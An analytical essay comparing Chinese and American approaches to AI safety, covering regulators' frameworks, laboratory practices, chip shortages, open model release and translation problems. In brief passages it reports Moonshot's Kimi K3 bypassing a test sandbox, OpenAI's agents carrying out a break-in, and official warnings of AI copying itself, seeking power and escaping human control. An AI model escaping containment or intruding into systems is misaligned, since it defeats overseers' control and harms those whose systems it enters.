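Chinese officials have discussed catastrophic AI risk for longer than comparisons with the United States suggest. The country's internet regulator has published three versions of a safety framework, none of them binding. In the first, from September 2024, it would not rule out that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. In the second, from 2025, it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In the third, from September 2026, it warned of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

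On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Such standards could cover training and internal testing, which the 2023 rules leave out.

*Qiushi* printed its own warning two weeks later. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青, 2026), an essay on the global governance of AI, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that people did not expect and might even threaten human survival. A shorter version on the journal's website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), repeated the passage word for word on 27 November, so its inclusion was probably not an editor's oversight.

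According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the warning is one sentence in a long essay that gives more space to inequality between countries, slow negotiations and the harm done by export controls. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's view rather than new policy. The essay does not call for a slowdown, and in September China's foreign ministry had dismissed such calls from American AI leaders as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026).

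Officials can worry about losing control of AI and still expect to keep it. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting the system down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. That might work on a system in a Chinese data centre if somebody noticed the problem in time, but it would do little about a model that people in other countries had already downloaded.

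### What Chinese laboratories do

Graylin found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. They paid little attention to the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons, and mostly did not prioritize loss of control. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. These are impressions from conversations with unnamed people around one conference, so they are better evidence of attitudes than of how much safety work is done.

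Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference and wrote for the same collection, was more hopeful. He describes a network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies that share the work a single AI safety institute does elsewhere. Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the most technically capable of them. It trains large models itself and runs OpenCompass, which tests models on hundreds of benchmarks. It also studies robot safety and how models work internally. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It separates "yellow lines", which are early warnings, from "red lines" that no model should cross.

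Graylin and Triolo can both be right if institutes do most of China's catastrophic-risk work while companies wait for instructions. In that case, comparing only companies' safety teams would understate China's effort. But an institute that finds a danger may be unable to act on it. Triolo saw little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory has legal power to examine another developer's model before release. The laboratory also competes with the companies whose models it might have to judge.

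The government and the companies are not fully separate either. Graylin says DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and thinks its valuation rests partly on an expectation of state support. The table shows the main differences.

| Kind of work | Chinese government | Chinese developers | American government | American developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophe | Warnings and guidance, with standards planned | Little at most companies, more at research institutes | State laws on safety plans and a voluntary federal commitment | Frameworks, teams and tests of very uneven quality |
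| Content control | Binding rules and tests | Filters and tests to meet the rules | Few general rules | Companies' own policies |
| Product reliability | Some duties for developers of agents | A low priority at DeepSeek, with little evidence elsewhere | Liability law and rules for particular industries | Slow improvement at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic |

DeepSeek's entry for reliability is based on 凤凰网科技, which quotes Liang as saying that the company regards hallucination, a model's habit of making things up, as a product problem that it will fix but does not prioritize. This is the most direct support for the common claim in the evidence about Chinese companies, because a founder who wants AGI is explaining why a fault that bothers customers can wait.

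However, a more commercial company does not clearly do better. In the tests collected by the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba's model was slightly more truthful than DeepSeek's but worse at judging its own accuracy. DeepSeek also does not seem to have put the effort it saves on reliability into preventing catastrophe. Thorbecke notes that Liang co-authored a DeepSeek paper warning that agents can behave in "untrustworthy" ways. Yet the company has published no frontier safety framework.

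### Chips and catching up

Chip shortages could explain both China's interest in applications and its laboratories' neglect of catastrophic risk. American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips freely. A company that cannot train the largest models has good reason to compete on price and usefulness, and it has fewer chips to spare for safety tests. Froman leaves open whether China chose its strategy or was forced into it.

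凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), another account of Liang's meeting, reports that DeepSeek has computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and is trying to catch up with one-twentieth of what the Americans have. If an American rival with 400,000 such chips used 6% of them for safety research, the share that Anthropic reported for its research computing, that would be 24,000 chips, more than DeepSeek's total.

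Several people told Graylin that laboratories short of chips are more likely to neglect safety, and that the United States would supply more chips if it cared about safety. Many of the people he met wanted Washington to relax its restrictions, so they had a reason to make this argument. A test that needs a thousand chips could plausibly be the first thing a laboratory cuts when chips run out. But a company with new chips could just as easily use them to train its next model, especially in a country with nearly 1,000 large language models. In the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources make a crowded race more dangerous.

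Being behind the United States may affect Chinese developers' investment in safety, apart from the effect of chips. Liang put the gap at 12 to 18 months. Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to rely on American work on alignment and security. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that worry Americans, and suggested that developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". A developer with the same aim as OpenAI could reason this way if it were a year behind.

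In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 model bypassed a sandbox (a closed test environment) at the British AI Security Institute. The evidence that Chinese models are too weak to cause such trouble is therefore out of date.

### Open models

Most leading Chinese models are free to download, while most leading American ones run only on their developers' computers. Once people have downloaded a faulty model, DeepSeek cannot withdraw it the way OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, and anyone with the right skills can remove the model's safeguards by retraining it. Careful testing before release therefore matters more for open models.

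Open release also has safety advantages. Outside researchers can examine a model without asking permission, and companies can adapt it for defence. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because more restricted American models were less useful for the work.

Developers with the same aim can differ on whether to release their models openly. Liang and Altman both want AGI, but Liang regards openness as part of DeepSeek's purpose and a way to improve its chances of success, while OpenAI keeps its best models closed. If researchers found that Chinese models were easier to misuse, they would have to rule out open release as the cause before attributing the difference to developers' attitudes to AGI.

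### Evidence in two languages

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Triolo writes that in China it has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to loss of control. If a Chinese company reports a large *anquan* team, its members might be censors, cybersecurity specialists or alignment researchers, and readers can't tell which from the English translation "safety team". Differences in terminology can also lead Western readers to overlook Chinese work. Thorbecke reports Qian's view that many Westerners don't realise how far along China is in self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers use other terms for it.

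Censorship adds to the problem. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that a nearly complete Chinese translation of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, omitted the paragraph naming the Communist Party as a threat. Another publication removed everything about China from its summary of the forecast *AI 2027*. Editors who make such cuts may be equally cautious when writing about Chinese companies.

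There is little public material about Moonshot or Alibaba to compare with the resignation letters and lawsuits about OpenAI. The absence of a Chinese counterpart to David Robinson could mean that safety staff at Chinese companies are content, that few of these companies have safety staff, or that those who leave keep quiet.

### How the four hypotheses fare

Comparing the two countries is a poor test of whether aiming for AGI lowers a company's safety effort, because both have companies with that aim. DeepSeek fits this hypothesis, since it has a strong AGI aim and shows little sign of work on preventing catastrophes or improving reliability. Anthropic fits the opposite hypothesis, that aiming for AGI raises safety effort, so neither hypothesis fits both companies.

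The comparison only partly supports the idea that aiming for AGI changes the kind of safety work developers do. As the idea predicts, American laboratories talk more about AGI and do more work on catastrophic risk. But it also predicts that Chinese developers should be ahead on reliability, and there is no good evidence that they are. It further predicts that DeepSeek should do more work on catastrophic risk than its more commercial Chinese competitors, but DeepSeek does not appear to do so.

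The comparison best fits the hypothesis that developers' aims matter little compared with competition, leadership and law. Chinese developers with different aims all do the content tests required by law, and Graylin found few that did much more. They are all short of chips and behind the leading developers, and either fact could explain why they leave catastrophic risk to others. The support for the hypothesis is modest because it depends heavily on anonymous interviews and a handful of companies.

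China's planned standards could provide a better test. If the standards require checks for loss of control, and DeepSeek and Alibaba both start running them, the law will have changed the behavior of two companies with different aims. If both companies do only the minimum until their models catch up with the American ones, their position in the race will look like the better explanation.
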